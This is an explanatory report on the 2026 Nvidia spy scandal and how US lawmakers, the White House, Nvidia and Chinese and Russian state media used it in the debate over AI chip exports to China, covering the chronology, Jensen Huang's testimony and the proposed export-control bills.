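# How commentators framed the 2026 Nvidia spy scandal in the US debate over chip exports to China

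## What happened, and what the chip rules were

The Nvidia spy scandal began on October 29, 2026, when the New York Times reported that Chinese intelligence had targeted Jensen Huang, co-founder and chief executive of the American chipmaker. The newspaper said US intelligence officials had determined that Alice Huang, a Chinese business executive close to him, was passing information to Beijing. The two are not related. It also linked her to Megaspeed International, a Singapore data center company that US investigators suspect of diverting restricted Nvidia chips to China. As of December 1, prosecutors had announced no charges in the Megaspeed case, and no court had tested the claim about Alice Huang. China's government calls the spying allegation a smear, and Jensen Huang denies giving her any secrets.

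Politicians and commentators quickly used the news in an older argument over whether the United States should sell AI chips to China at all. They agreed on most of the dates but drew opposite conclusions from them. To follow that argument, readers need to know something about the chips and the rules that governed their sale before the story broke.

### Why governments fight over AI chips

A data center trains an AI model by repeating simple arithmetic an enormous number of times, adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model predicts its data well. Nvidia's chips do this arithmetic in parallel, and a large training run connects many thousands of them. Running the finished model takes similar hardware. A country's supply of advanced chips therefore limits how capable its models can be and how many companies, laboratories or military units can use them at once.

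Chip sales are hard for governments to control because the same chips serve civilian and military purposes. A cluster that trains a customer service chatbot can also train a model that finds flaws in software or sorts satellite images, and a seller cannot tell from an order form which use the buyer intends. The United States began imposing major restrictions on sales to China in 2022. *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang and China* (Mollman, 2026) describes their aim as limiting Beijing's access to computing technology with possible military and national security uses.

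The chip rules were export controls, under which a company may sell certain goods abroad only with a government license, or not at all. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes these rules, decides on license applications and investigates breaches. Whether a sale needs a license depends on the product, the destination country, the buyer and the buyer's planned use. The controls still apply after the first sale, so a company that lawfully buys chips in Southeast Asia and ships them to China without permission also breaks the US rule. Officials call this diversion, and smuggling is diversion by concealment. The Commerce Department also keeps a trade blacklist of foreign companies that exporters may not supply without special permission. The Justice Department handles criminal cases. During the scandal, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary for industry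 and security, oversaw BIS and reported to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

### The rules on the eve of the scandal

After 2022 Nvidia offered Chinese customers less powerful chips designed to stay within the export limits. Huang argued that the limits were a mistake because selling American chips to Chinese companies keeps them dependent on American technology, while blocking sales sends their business to domestic suppliers such as Huawei and helps those suppliers replace Nvidia. Officials and lawmakers who disagree with him say that Chinese access to advanced chips is itself the security problem, regardless of who gains market share. Much of the later argument about the scandal repeats this disagreement.

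Huang seldom went to Washington until 2025, when he began going more often as President Donald Trump's administration weighed new restrictions. Mollman, citing the Times, reports that Huang also traveled to Trump's Mar-a-Lago resort to argue that American chipmakers should compete in China. Huang got part of what he wanted in December 2025, when Trump announced that the United States would allow shipments of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, according to *How Nvidia’s Jensen Huang got entangled* (2026), a Reuters chronology published by BNN Bloomberg.

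The H200 belongs to an older generation of Nvidia chips. Under the new policy, BIS could license its sale to approved Chinese customers case by case, and the US government would take 25 percent of the sales revenue. Accounts of the deal differ in small ways that can mislead. ABC News' *Nvidia responds to report that its CEO was allegedly targeted* (2026) dates the deal to January 2026, when the Commerce Department wrote the change into its rules, and describes the government's share as a quarter of the profits. A quarter of sales is considerably more than a quarter of profits. On a $1 billion order, the government would receive $250 million regardless of what the chips cost to make.

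Blackwell, the newer generation, stayed off limits. Trump had considered allowing those sales as well in 2025 before he backed away from the idea.

Chinese companies could still use chips they were not allowed to buy by renting them through remote access. A customer in Shanghai, for example, could send its work over the internet to a data center in Malaysia and get the results back, while the chips stayed in Malaysia. The rules restricted the movement of chips but not this kind of rental, and the Commerce Department moved to close the gap only in November 2026. A headline about Chinese companies using Nvidia technology could therefore describe a licensed purchase, a lawful rental or a crime, and commentators did not always specify which they meant.

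### Megaspeed before the headlines

Megaspeed built its business in the part of the market where these distinctions are hardest to enforce. The company was called 7Road International until March 2023, when it changed its name and expanded into cloud computing for AI. Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, became managing director that month. Corporate records cited by the Wall Street Journal show that she had resigned as a director by November 10 of that year. But the Journal reported that she continued to act as a leader of the company and introduced herself to a business partner as its chief executive as late as August 2025. Megaspeed joined an Nvidia partnership program in November 2023, and people familiar with the matter told the Journal that Alice Huang met Jensen Huang at an Nvidia event in California in early 2024.

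The Commerce Department began looking into Megaspeed in 2024, and the case later passed to the Justice Department. In October 2025 the Times reported that Huang and Alice Huang had been socializing and that federal investigators were examining whether Megaspeed had sent advanced chips to China. That story drew a much smaller reaction than the scandal did the following autumn. The allegation of espionage was new in October 2026, and it raised the question of what the White House had known.

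Relations between the two governments were also delicate. Trump had invited Huang to accompany him to China in May 2026, and Huang attended the White House state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, in September. China was the host of the November summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, in Shenzhen.

### From the first report to the resignation

The Times story, published on Thursday, October 29, also reported that officials had briefed Trump on the intelligence findings and that he had taken no action. In Nvidia's first response, a spokesperson told ABC News that Huang talks with thousands of customer executives every year and that his dealings with Alice Huang were "not unusual or unexpected." The spokesperson added that the company was confident the government would tell Nvidia if it considered anyone a threat to American industry. On October 30, Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson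 for China's Foreign Ministry, called the reports baseless. On October 31, Trump defended the "brilliant" Nvidia chief and said Washington was looking "very closely" at the issue, according to New Vision's *AI and spies* (2026), an Agence France-Presse (AFP) chronology.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections that followed on November 3. They do not take control until early January, so Republicans would run the first inquiries.

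The next day, November 4, three Republican chairmen in the House of Representatives wrote to Huang, asking him to attend a closed briefing on November 18 and giving him a week to reply, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*. They were John Moolenaar of the select committee on China, Brian Mast of Foreign Affairs and Rick Crawford of Intelligence. All three belong to the president's party, and they sent the letter before Huang had admitted anything.

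On Sunday, November 8, Huang told Nvidia's employees in an email that he had been unfaithful to his wife. The email, which the company published as *A Message to Our Company*, named no one, and in it he promised to cooperate with an investigation that the board was opening that day. (Some chronologies give November 9, but the company's own releases carry the earlier date.)

On November 8, Nvidia announced that a committee of independent directors, with outside counsel, would look into reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang. The board declared its confidence in him and wrote that it saw "no reason to believe" the affair had exposed company secrets or harmed national security. Huang's defenders can fairly cite that statement as the company's position, but it is weak evidence of what happened because the directors wrote it on the day they opened the inquiry, before anyone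 had examined the records. Two days later, the independent directors hired Joon Kim, a former acting US attorney in New York, and his law firm to do the work, according to Nvidia.

Nvidia's shares fell as much as 8 percent on November 9, a loss of about $300 billion in market value. Trump said the same day that the FBI was "looking into" a related matter. Neither the FBI nor the Justice Department has confirmed an investigation of Huang.

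Four days later, on Thursday, November 12, Nvidia announced that he had resigned as president, chief executive and director with immediate effect, after 33 years. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive, and Harvey C. Jones became the board's first chair. *AI and spies* (2026), a later AFP chronology in The New Indian Express, records that day's reactions. Trump suggested Tim Cook, formerly of Apple, as the successor. Beijing accused Washington of using the spying claims as a pretext for a technological "blockade." Megaspeed announced that it was checking its compliance with export controls and would work with the US government.

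On the evening of the resignation, the three House chairmen wrote again, asking Huang for a transcribed interview on December 1 and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, for another on December 2. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, called Huang to a public hearing on December 3. Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* that leaders of both parties favored an investigation but differed on what it should examine. John Thune, the Senate's Republican majority leader, supported looking at Huang's possible influence on chip policy but thought it wrong to make assumptions about how close Huang was to Trump. The Democratic leader, Charles Schumer, wanted to know what Trump knew when he invited Huang aboard Air Force One. Lawmakers were also discussing adding tougher chip controls to the National Defense Authorization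 Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill, which nearly always passes and so attracts measures that might fail alone.

### The new rule and the return

Over the next eleven days, official attention to Megaspeed grew, while support for Huang's return spread in the technology industry and then in the White House.

On November 13 Malaysian authorities disclosed that they were investigating Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed subsidiary, over the possible diversion of advanced chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly criticized the Commerce Department for failing to blacklist Megaspeed, a step he said several other departments had supported for months. Who had been slow to act then became part of the story. On November 15 Megaspeed stated that Alice Huang had left more than a year earlier and had no role there. An open letter reported the same day called for Huang's reinstatement and had more than 158,000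 signatures, including Elon Musk's. Trump said he was open to the idea.

The Commerce Department announced its new rule on November 16. It extends licensing requirements to large-scale remote access by companies headquartered in China, Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes, and it tightens controls on shipments of advanced chips within five countries, including Singapore. This was the government's first change of policy after the scandal broke. The same administration had opened the H200 trade less than a year earlier. The two measures do not formally conflict, because the November rule covers rented computing and chips outside China, while the H200 policy covers licensed sales to customers inside China.

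On November 17, the Commerce and Justice Departments confirmed in a joint statement that Justice was leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed. Most earlier accounts of the inquiry had relied on unnamed officials.

On November 23 Nvidia reinstated Huang in all his posts after a unanimous board vote. The board said it was confident that his return posed no national security risk, citing "input from senior levels of the United States government." It made the decision before finishing its own investigation, which it said would continue, and relied partly on assurances from an administration whose conduct Congress was about to examine. Nvidia kept Jones as chair, announced a new board committee on national security and export controls, and began looking for a chief compliance officer.

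### Three days before Congress

Huang agreed to appear after committee leaders warned that they would use their subpoena powers, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang heads to Congress* (2026). On Tuesday, December 1, he spent 11 to 12 hours in a closed session with the House committees on Foreign Affairs and China. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang faces a widening probe as livid lawmakers demand answers* (2026), an Associated Press account published by ABC News, describes members of both parties coming out angry. Under oath, Huang repeatedly said that he did not know or could not recall details of his company's dealings with Megaspeed. Mast spoke of "willful blindness." Gregory Meeks, the Democrat in line to take over Mast's committee in January, said the session was only the beginning. Teter gave a closed interview the next day.

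The public hearing took place on Thursday, December 3, before the Senate Banking Committee. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology and that America should get the most advanced chips first and in the largest numbers. He flatly denied ever giving Alice Huang sensitive or confidential information. He also said that he did not believe at the time that she was a spy, and that the government never gave him a defensive briefing about her, which is a warning that a foreign service might be targeting him. On chips, he testified only about what he and Nvidia believed. He said that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so. Both statements could be true even if Megaspeed had diverted chips on a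 large scale.

Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that under questioning Huang told Scott he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had followed the rules. He also disclosed that Trump had called him twice while he was away from the company. Some senators bluntly accused him of lying about chip sales in China, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). The Republican Pete Ricketts called for subpoenas of Nvidia's directors.

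Scott first asked Lutnick to testify on December 10, but Lutnick is now due to give a transcribed interview on December 17. The Banking Committee has authorized a subpoena in case he does not appear. Once Democrats take over in January, Meeks plans to call Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio before the House committee.

### The main views

Commentators who accept this chronology still disagree on what the scandal is about. Some see a security failure that calls for tighter controls, while others see a campaign by "China hawks," people who favor a more confrontational policy toward China, including strict limits on chip exports. Michael McFaul, a Stanford political scientist and former US ambassador to Russia, used the occasion to argue for what he calls a "Goldilocks" strategy, a course between containing China and cooperating with it.

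| What the scandal is about | Who holds the view | Policy it favors |
|---|---|---|
| A security failure showing that China exploits weak chip controls | Many members of Congress in both parties, among them Moolenaar | Tighter export controls, including a ban on selling the most powerful chips to China and checks on where chips end up |
| A political witch hunt against China | Chinese and Russian state media | An end to US technology restrictions that Beijing regards as a blockade |
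| A leak that served China hawks | Some of Huang's defenders and some critics on the left | No new curbs on the strength of the leak; for Huang's defenders, continued American competition in the Chinese market |
| A test of how to compete with China without cutting all ties | McFaul | Selective decoupling: cutting economic ties where security is at stake and keeping them elsewhere |

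## The view in Congress that the scandal calls for tighter curbs

On November 12, the day Huang resigned, John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, told reporters that the affair mattered for chip policy as well as for counterintelligence. He said Huang had been "one of the strongest proponents for not having export controls" and that the news "shines a whole new light on that discussion." Mollenkamp reported that Moolenaar wanted to know how Chinese intelligence might be shaping Huang's outlook, how that outlook was shaping national security policy, and what privileged information Chinese intelligence might have obtained through Huang.

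Other Republicans drew the connection with varying confidence. Thune, though cautious, thought the nature of the association and the security interests at stake justified a Senate inquiry. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the same day that he favored limiting China's access to advanced chips and saw "a developing consensus in Congress" for doing so, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, later called Huang's alleged actions "borderline espionage," as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang faces Congress behind closed doors and under oath*.

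Put together, these remarks amount to an argument with roughly the following steps:

1. Huang had the president's ear and used it to argue against export controls.
2. A woman whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence was close to him.
3. Chinese intelligence may therefore have influenced his advice, or learned from him what the White House was planning.
4. Trump relaxed the controls, most notably on the H200, after hearing that advice, so the relaxed policy may not serve the national interest.
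5. A president could relax controls again on the word of one trusted visitor, so Congress should write the limits into law.

Huang's testimony supports the claim about access, and he admits the relationship, though he says he never suspected her. Lawmakers have asked whether Chinese intelligence influenced what he told Trump, but that remains unproven.

### The Democratic version

Democrats direct most of their questions about the same events at the government. Schumer asked on November 12 whether someone had told officials not to investigate because of Trump's relationship with Huang. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, asked for a classified briefing for members of Congress and named Gregory Meeks as one of two Democrats leading the party's own inquiries.

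Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, made this version of the argument most bluntly at the hearing on December 3. "The main questions here are not about who Mr. Huang slept with," she said, according to Hendrix's (2026) *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. She wanted to know how he had increased his company's profits at the expense of national security, and why the government had let him.

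In *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026), Warren also said that Nvidia had sold nearly a million advanced chips to China, some of them to Chinese military companies, and that the Commerce Department had cleared the exports and reportedly silenced investigators who were looking into Megaspeed. She said Huang had successfully lobbied to remove chip restrictions from the previous year's defense bill, which gave Nvidia another year without new limits. She listed $1 million that Huang gave to Trump's inauguration, another $1 million for a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, and $25 million that Nvidia pledged to the ballroom Trump is building at the White House. She added that Trump apparently owns tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia stock and that Lutnick's family evidently holds some too.

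Her list shows that Nvidia paid for access and that the administration made decisions Nvidia wanted, but not that it made them in exchange for the money. Meeks raised the same connection in the House interview, noting that the H200 decision came a month after the ballroom donation. Huang answered that the two were unrelated.

### Why both parties want the same bills

The two versions blame different people but lead to much the same legislation. Reuters listed four bills that lawmakers were pressing their colleagues to pass in the week of Huang's resignation. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress more power over exports of advanced AI chips. Republicans who think a compromised executive misled the president and Democrats who think the president did a favor for a donor both have reason to vote for it, because Congress could then stop a sale that the White House had approved.

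The Chip Security Act, which would require companies to track the location of advanced processors, also appeals to both parties. Republicans see it as a way to catch smugglers. Democrats think it would also produce evidence that a reluctant Commerce Department would find harder to ignore.

The other two bills are less closely related to the scandal. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department tools to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips abroad, but Warren complains that the department already had tools and did not use them. The Match Act would press US allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. It has almost nothing to do with Huang or Megaspeed, and its place on the list suggests that supporters of tighter controls were using the scandal to advance measures they already wanted.

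The parties differ more over whom to question. Republican chairmen called Huang and Nvidia's lawyer first, while Democrats plan to concentrate on the administration, but several Republican senators have pressed just as hard for Lutnick's testimony. Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican on the Banking Committee, predicted that Warren, whom he already called chairman, and a number of his Republican colleagues would "put the screws to these people" even if Trump pressured his party to drop the issue. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026), which quotes him, raises the possibility that the bills could win two-thirds of each chamber, enough to override a Trump veto.

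### What Huang told the House committees

The two House committees questioned Huang under oath on December 1 and released a 253-page transcript three days later. *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony* (Mollman, 2026) and *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (NPR, 2026) report the main answers.

| Subject | Huang's testimony |
|---|---|
| Access to the administration | Trump and Lutnick were his two main contacts. He spoke with Trump a handful of times a year, generally by phone, and met Lutnick about as often. He usually stepped away to take Trump's calls alone. |
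| Records | He routinely removes text messages. He could not recall whether he had deleted any that he exchanged with Trump or Lutnick. |
| Lobbying | Alice Huang never asked him to oppose tighter controls or to press Trump to allow H200 or Blackwell sales. He had direct contact with senior Chinese officials, and they never asked him to either. |
| Confidences | He never discussed his conversations with Trump with Alice Huang. He did not recall her being present when he communicated with the president. |
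| Devices | He did not believe that she ever had unmonitored access to his devices. He did believe that he once fell asleep in a room with her while his devices were there, in Shanghai in 2024. |
| Megaspeed | Nvidia's site visits found no evidence to support claims of smuggling. He learned only afterward that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in 2025, and he did not know why. |
| The ballroom donation | The White House asked for Nvidia's support. He did not know who made the request, but it was not Trump or, to his knowledge, Lutnick. |

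He was firmest about lobbying. When asked whether Alice Huang had made such requests, he replied, "Absolutely not, sir." Even if that is true, part of Moolenaar's question remains open, because people can influence a friend's opinions without asking for anything. He was less certain when asked about devices and confidences, which raise a different danger, that she got information from him. The messages he removed might have helped settle both matters. Any texts he exchanged with Trump or Lutnick may still be on their phones, where investigators could look for them.

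Huang said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's count. One questioner asked whether he had a memory disorder. He confirmed that he spoke with Trump after the committee asked him to appear, but said they did not discuss his testimony.

The chairmen left the interview with a somewhat different charge from the one Moolenaar had raised in November. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026), a statement from that evening, he called Huang "very naive" about China and said he found it hard to believe that anyone in that position could be so oblivious to the threat of espionage. He also told reporters that Huang's "national security credibility has taken a serious hit," according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026). A compromised adviser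 promotes another government's interests, whereas a naive one may believe everything he tells the president but fail to ask who his customers and friends are. Mast's phrase, "willful blindness," falls between the two. The phrase also has legal significance, since US export regulations allow officials to infer that a person knew something if he willfully avoided learning it, and Huang's defense relies heavily on what he did not know or believe.

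Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, drew similar criticism the next day. In a statement published by the House Select Committee on China, Moolenaar complained that Teter could not give straight answers about Nvidia's compliance or its dealings with companies linked to Alice Huang. By Moolenaar's account, Teter also revealed a secret agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, in which Nvidia promised not to move certain critical technology to the United States as a condition of buying Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment.

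### The Senate hearing

Huang was the only witness before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. Tim Scott, who chaired the hearing, said in his opening statement that "our national security was jeopardized" and that it still was. He described reports of smuggling, of intermediaries in third countries, and of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. If advanced chips were going to China, he said, "that door must be slammed shut." He told Huang he could join "the cleanup crew or the coverup crew," and said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter.

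When Scott asked whether Megaspeed or anyone else was behind the smuggling, Huang conceded that it had happened but did not name Megaspeed. He explained that Nvidia sells chips to companies that assemble computers, which sell the computers to data centers and cloud providers, with "sources of leakages" along the way. Nvidia could comply fully with the law and its chips could still be diverted further down the chain.

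Huang meant this as a defense of Nvidia, but it is also his most useful statement for supporters of tighter curbs. If Nvidia has obeyed every rule and smugglers still get its chips into China, the rules or their enforcement must have a gap. Warren went further and took the concession as proof that Huang had lied when he insisted earlier that there was no evidence of smuggling, an accusation she had already made in her opening statement.

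Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, pressed Huang about companies that rent out computing power, including to users who may have links to China's military. Huang replied that those users were not his customers and that identifying them was "a real problem for the world, for us." He offered a partial remedy, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence technology, which helps verify the identity and location of chips after sale. But he acknowledged that some customers and countries might refuse to use it, as Mollman and Feldman report. Smugglers are presumably among the least likely to accept it, which is one reason lawmakers want to make location checks compulsory.

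When Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, asked about legal sales, Huang argued that older generations of American chips should compete abroad wherever Washington permits it. Britt called that "totally unacceptable" given the threat he acknowledged from Beijing, and suggested that his mistakes came more from arrogance than naivety. Huang also told her that Nvidia was still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed, some of which it had learned about from recent news reports.

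Pete Ricketts of Nebraska focused on Huang's honesty. When he asked whether Huang had misled Nvidia's board, Huang said he "did not volunteer" his affairs to the directors and that they had not asked him directly until recently. "I don't believe a single word that you say," Ricketts told him. Scott said export control bills from Ricketts and fellow Republicans Dave McCormick and Jim Banks belonged in the defense bill, and that he hoped Huang would support some of them.

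The administration defended both its record and Huang's. A White House spokesperson said the administration had been "very consistent" in keeping the most advanced chips from Chinese shell companies. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, which does not affect the criminal investigation of Megaspeed. Trump told Fox News on December 4 that he had seen nothing criminal in the testimony. He said the senators were rough on Huang, "and he deserved it perhaps," but the country had to protect its brilliant people.

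### The White House and Huang's return

By then lawmakers had a second decision to investigate, Huang's reinstatement as Nvidia's CEO. CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (2026) reports that administration officials spent the weekend before November 23 working out how to bring him back, and offered Nvidia assurances. *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026) cites a report by the news site Semafor that Trump dialed into a board meeting to argue for Huang's return. Steven Cheung, the White House communications director, confirmed that the president was "totally involved."

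Trump gave two accounts of his part. ABC News' *'I made the deal'* (2026) quotes him as saying that he had "convinced" the board. *Trump says he spoke to Nvidia's board before Jensen Huang's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also said the directors had asked him for an assurance on national security. The accounts are compatible, but it matters who raised security first, because a board is doing its job when it asks for an assessment and is under pressure when the president calls to urge a particular choice.

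Accounts of Vice President JD Vance's role also differ. *Huang told lawmakers Vance urged Nvidia board to reinstate him* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the China committee, said after the December 1 interview that Huang had told lawmakers that Vance urged the board to reinstate him. The transcript, as NPR reports it, supports a narrower claim. Huang testified that Vance offered by phone to have the administration reassure the directors that Huang's return posed no security risk and that he had done nothing unlawful. Huang then passed the offer to the board himself.

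Nvidia did not identify the officials who gave the assurances or explain what they were based on. Trump has also claimed that the reinstatement "stopped a market collapse," which is an economic reason for wanting Huang back and gives critics grounds to doubt that officials assessed the security risk impartially. The Justice Department's later statement does not make up for the missing explanation, because a foreign intelligence service can target someone who has broken no law. On December 4, eleven days after the board restored Huang to his posts, Nvidia told securities regulators that its investigation into his actions had found "material weaknesses" in its financial controls and that it would delay its quarterly report. Such weaknesses are serious enough that a significant error in the accounts could go unnoticed, but they concern bookkeeping and are not evidence of espionage.

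The White House's part in Huang's return weakens the Republican version of the argument, in which a compromised adviser deceived the president. If Huang had misled Trump, one would expect Trump to keep his distance once he learned of the suspicions about Alice Huang. By the Times' account, officials had briefed Trump before the story broke, yet he lobbied for Huang even after it became public. Trump's support for Huang strengthens the case against letting one person control chip policy, though for reasons closer to Warren's than to Moolenaar's.

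### The questioning of Lutnick

The inquiries are now turning to Lutnick. Lawmakers had already criticized him in November because the administration declined to add dozens of Chinese companies to the trade blacklist. Citing two people familiar with the situation, Reuters reported at the time that senior White House officials were discussing whether to push him out.

On December 1, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said that Lutnick was no longer willing to testify on December 10. Kennedy called that "a huge mistake" and promised to vote for a subpoena. Scott called the refusal "troubling and potentially telling," according to Inquisitr's *Tim Scott calls Lutnick's refusal to testify 'troubling and potentially telling'* (2026). Scott needed either Warren's agreement or a committee vote to compel Lutnick to testify.

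A day later the committee announced a sworn, transcribed interview for December 17, and Lutnick said he looked forward to "clearing the air," as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Lutnick looks forward to ‘clearing the air’ on Nvidia on 17 December*. The format had changed again by the start of Huang's hearing, when Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, asked for a subpoena and Scott replied that Lutnick had agreed to testify in open session. That is the plan as of December 5.

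The most serious allegation against Lutnick comes from a CBS News report that he and a senior Commerce official repeatedly blocked scrutiny of foreign companies suspected of funneling Nvidia chips to China. Lutnick called it "fake news." Khanna called for his impeachment on December 3 because of the report. Senators will also want to know why the Commerce Department's inquiry into Megaspeed stalled and what dealings Lutnick had with Huang, who named Lutnick as one of his two main contacts in the administration.

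### Does a suspect adviser make the advice wrong?

Even if the worst suspicions about Alice Huang are true, the identity of the people Jensen Huang was seeing doesn't affect whether he is right that blocking sales helps Nvidia's Chinese rivals more than it hurts China. That depends on how good the rivals' chips are (he says they can now do much of what Nvidia's do), how much Chinese companies still depend on Nvidia, and what China's military does with the hardware. Rejecting his argument because of who made it, or who may have influenced him, doesn't answer it.

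Lawmakers can judge Huang's advice apart from the fact that he met Alice Huang, and one part of it looks weak. He dismissed worries about military use as overblown, but the Chinese military had been "openly seeking" Nvidia's chips since 2019, according to a Times report from June that Talking Points Memo cites.

The lobbying also does not suggest that anyone was steering Nvidia's chief executive. Nvidia stood to earn a great deal from China, the world's largest semiconductor market, so he would be expected to oppose limits on sales there. Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that Nvidia and AMD, a rival American chipmaker, were both lobbying the administration in September, a month before the scandal, to remove or soften the chip provisions in the defense bill. Commercial interest is enough to explain both companies' lobbying. If Moolenaar is right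 about Mellanox, Nvidia had also accommodated Beijing to close a business deal in 2020, three years before Alice Huang became managing director of Megaspeed.

Showing influence would take different evidence, such as a position that Huang changed after he met her or a message in which she asked him to raise something with Trump. Huang denies under oath that she ever made such a request. His opposition to the controls before the scandal broke doesn't settle the question, because the relationship began before it became news.

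Moolenaar's argument is persuasive where Trump relied on Huang's word instead of his reasoning. Anyone can examine the claim that sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, but outsiders have to trust whoever assures them that a customer is not diverting chips. Warren told the hearing that Huang had claimed to have counted every one of Megaspeed's chips, and that some of them were now reportedly turning up in Shanghai. If so, officials have good reason to check for themselves instead of accepting Nvidia's assurances, whether the cause was espionage, carelessness or profit.

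If Huang passed on what Trump told him, tighter limits on chip exports would not have prevented it. Warning executives whom foreign intelligence services may be targeting would be more likely to prevent such a leak, and so would rules about who may discuss unannounced policy with the president.

### The case that does not depend on Alice Huang

Supporters of the bills can fairly reply that their case never depended on Alice Huang. Scott's opening statement at the hearing rested on smuggling, intermediaries and remote access, and Jensen Huang conceded the smuggling. Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote in November that he had warned the administration "from the start" about both smuggling and remote access, and that Nvidia and Megaspeed were "just the tip of the iceberg." The legislative record supports him on the timing, since the AI Overwatch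 Act had been part of the defense bill since July, three months before the Times story. On this view, even if Alice Huang turned out to be an ordinary businesswoman, the chips would still be in China and the Commerce Department would still have to explain why it did not act sooner.

That position is much stronger than the argument about a compromised adviser. However, if the case was already sound in July, the scandal brought it attention and votes but very little evidence. Members who changed their minds because of the alleged affair did so for a reason that the bills' best advocates say they do not need.

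The reply also supports some of the proposals better than others. Diverted chips are a reason to track shipments, check who the final users are and punish companies that evade the rules. They have less bearing on whether Nvidia should sell older chips to approved Chinese customers under license, the question Britt and Huang were arguing about. Congress needs a separate reason to ban those sales, such as evidence that licensed chips strengthen China's military or its leading AI companies. And if officials had the power to stop Megaspeed and chose not to use it, a new law that relies on the same department could fail in the same way. Lutnick's answers on December 17 may therefore matter more to the design of the bills than what Huang remembers about Alice Huang.

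## The "witch hunt" argument in Chinese and Russian state media

Chinese state media accused the same lawmakers of persecuting Huang. On Monday, November 9, the day after he admitted the affair, the Global Times, a nationalist newspaper that the Communist Party controls, asked whether the case was about counterespionage or was "a political witch hunt." Its unsigned commentary, *Is investigation into Jensen Huang about counter-espionage* (2026), argues that the evidence comes from anonymous sources, that the timing and likely beneficiaries are suspicious, and that the case follows a pattern of political targeting. It also claims that Huang's Chinese ancestry invites suspicion and that the case is part of a quarrel between Democrats and the Trump administration over AI.

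Sputnik, an outlet of the Russian state media group Rossiya Segodnya, published the commentary the next day as *Is Investigation Into Jensen Huang About Counter-Espionage* (2026), with the same headline and wording. The Global Times had run the piece as opinion, but Sputnik filed it under news and gave the author as "Sputnik International." A reader who saw both versions could easily think that two newsrooms had reached the same conclusion separately. It is unclear whether the two outlets have a standing agreement to exchange articles or Sputnik just picked this one up, and the matching text alone does not show that Moscow and Beijing coordinated the message.

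Sputnik's own reporting on the case was drier. On November 13, its *Ousted Nvidia CEO Summoned to Senate Over Reports of Relationship* (2026) quoted Tim Scott's letter calling Huang to the December hearing and noted that the letter's footnotes cited American newspaper reports about Alice Huang. It described her as a businesswoman "suspected of spying for the Chinese government" and gave Beijing's denial one sentence near the end. It did not mention a witch hunt, American party politics or Huang's ancestry. Sputnik seems to have passed on a Chinese argument without adding a Russian one, so the argument has to be judged on what the Global Times wrote.

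### What the Foreign Ministry said

China's government has been more careful than its newspaper. On October 30, the day after the first New York Times story, the Foreign Ministry called the report groundless and "nothing but a smear against China," according to the Global Times' *China dismisses NYT report* (2026). Spokesperson Guo Jiakun used almost the same words to answer a question at a regular briefing on November 9, according to Xinhua's *China rejects spy allegation linked to Nvidia CEO* (2026).

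The next day someone asked Guo to confirm whether Alice Huang is a Chinese national and where she is now. He repeated that the spy allegation was unsubstantiated and answered neither question, Deng (2026) reported for the Global Times in *US lawmakers' China chip push over Nvidia CEO's personal controversy*. Beijing could easily establish her nationality and whereabouts, though neither would prove or disprove that she was a spy. The ministry thus denied the charge without offering any facts that others could check.

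Kaiser Kuo, who lives in Beijing and hosts the China podcast Sinica, called the Foreign Ministry "quite disciplined" in an interview with his brother, *Chips, spies and a lame duck* (Kuo and Kuo, 2026). He said it had addressed only allegations that implicate Beijing directly, had answered foreign journalists' questions without volunteering anything, and had left speculation about motives to the Global Times, which "often plays bad cop to the Foreign Ministry's good cop." He added that, with Trump due in Shenzhen that week for the Asia-Pacific summit, officials were avoiding any discussion of his part in the affair.

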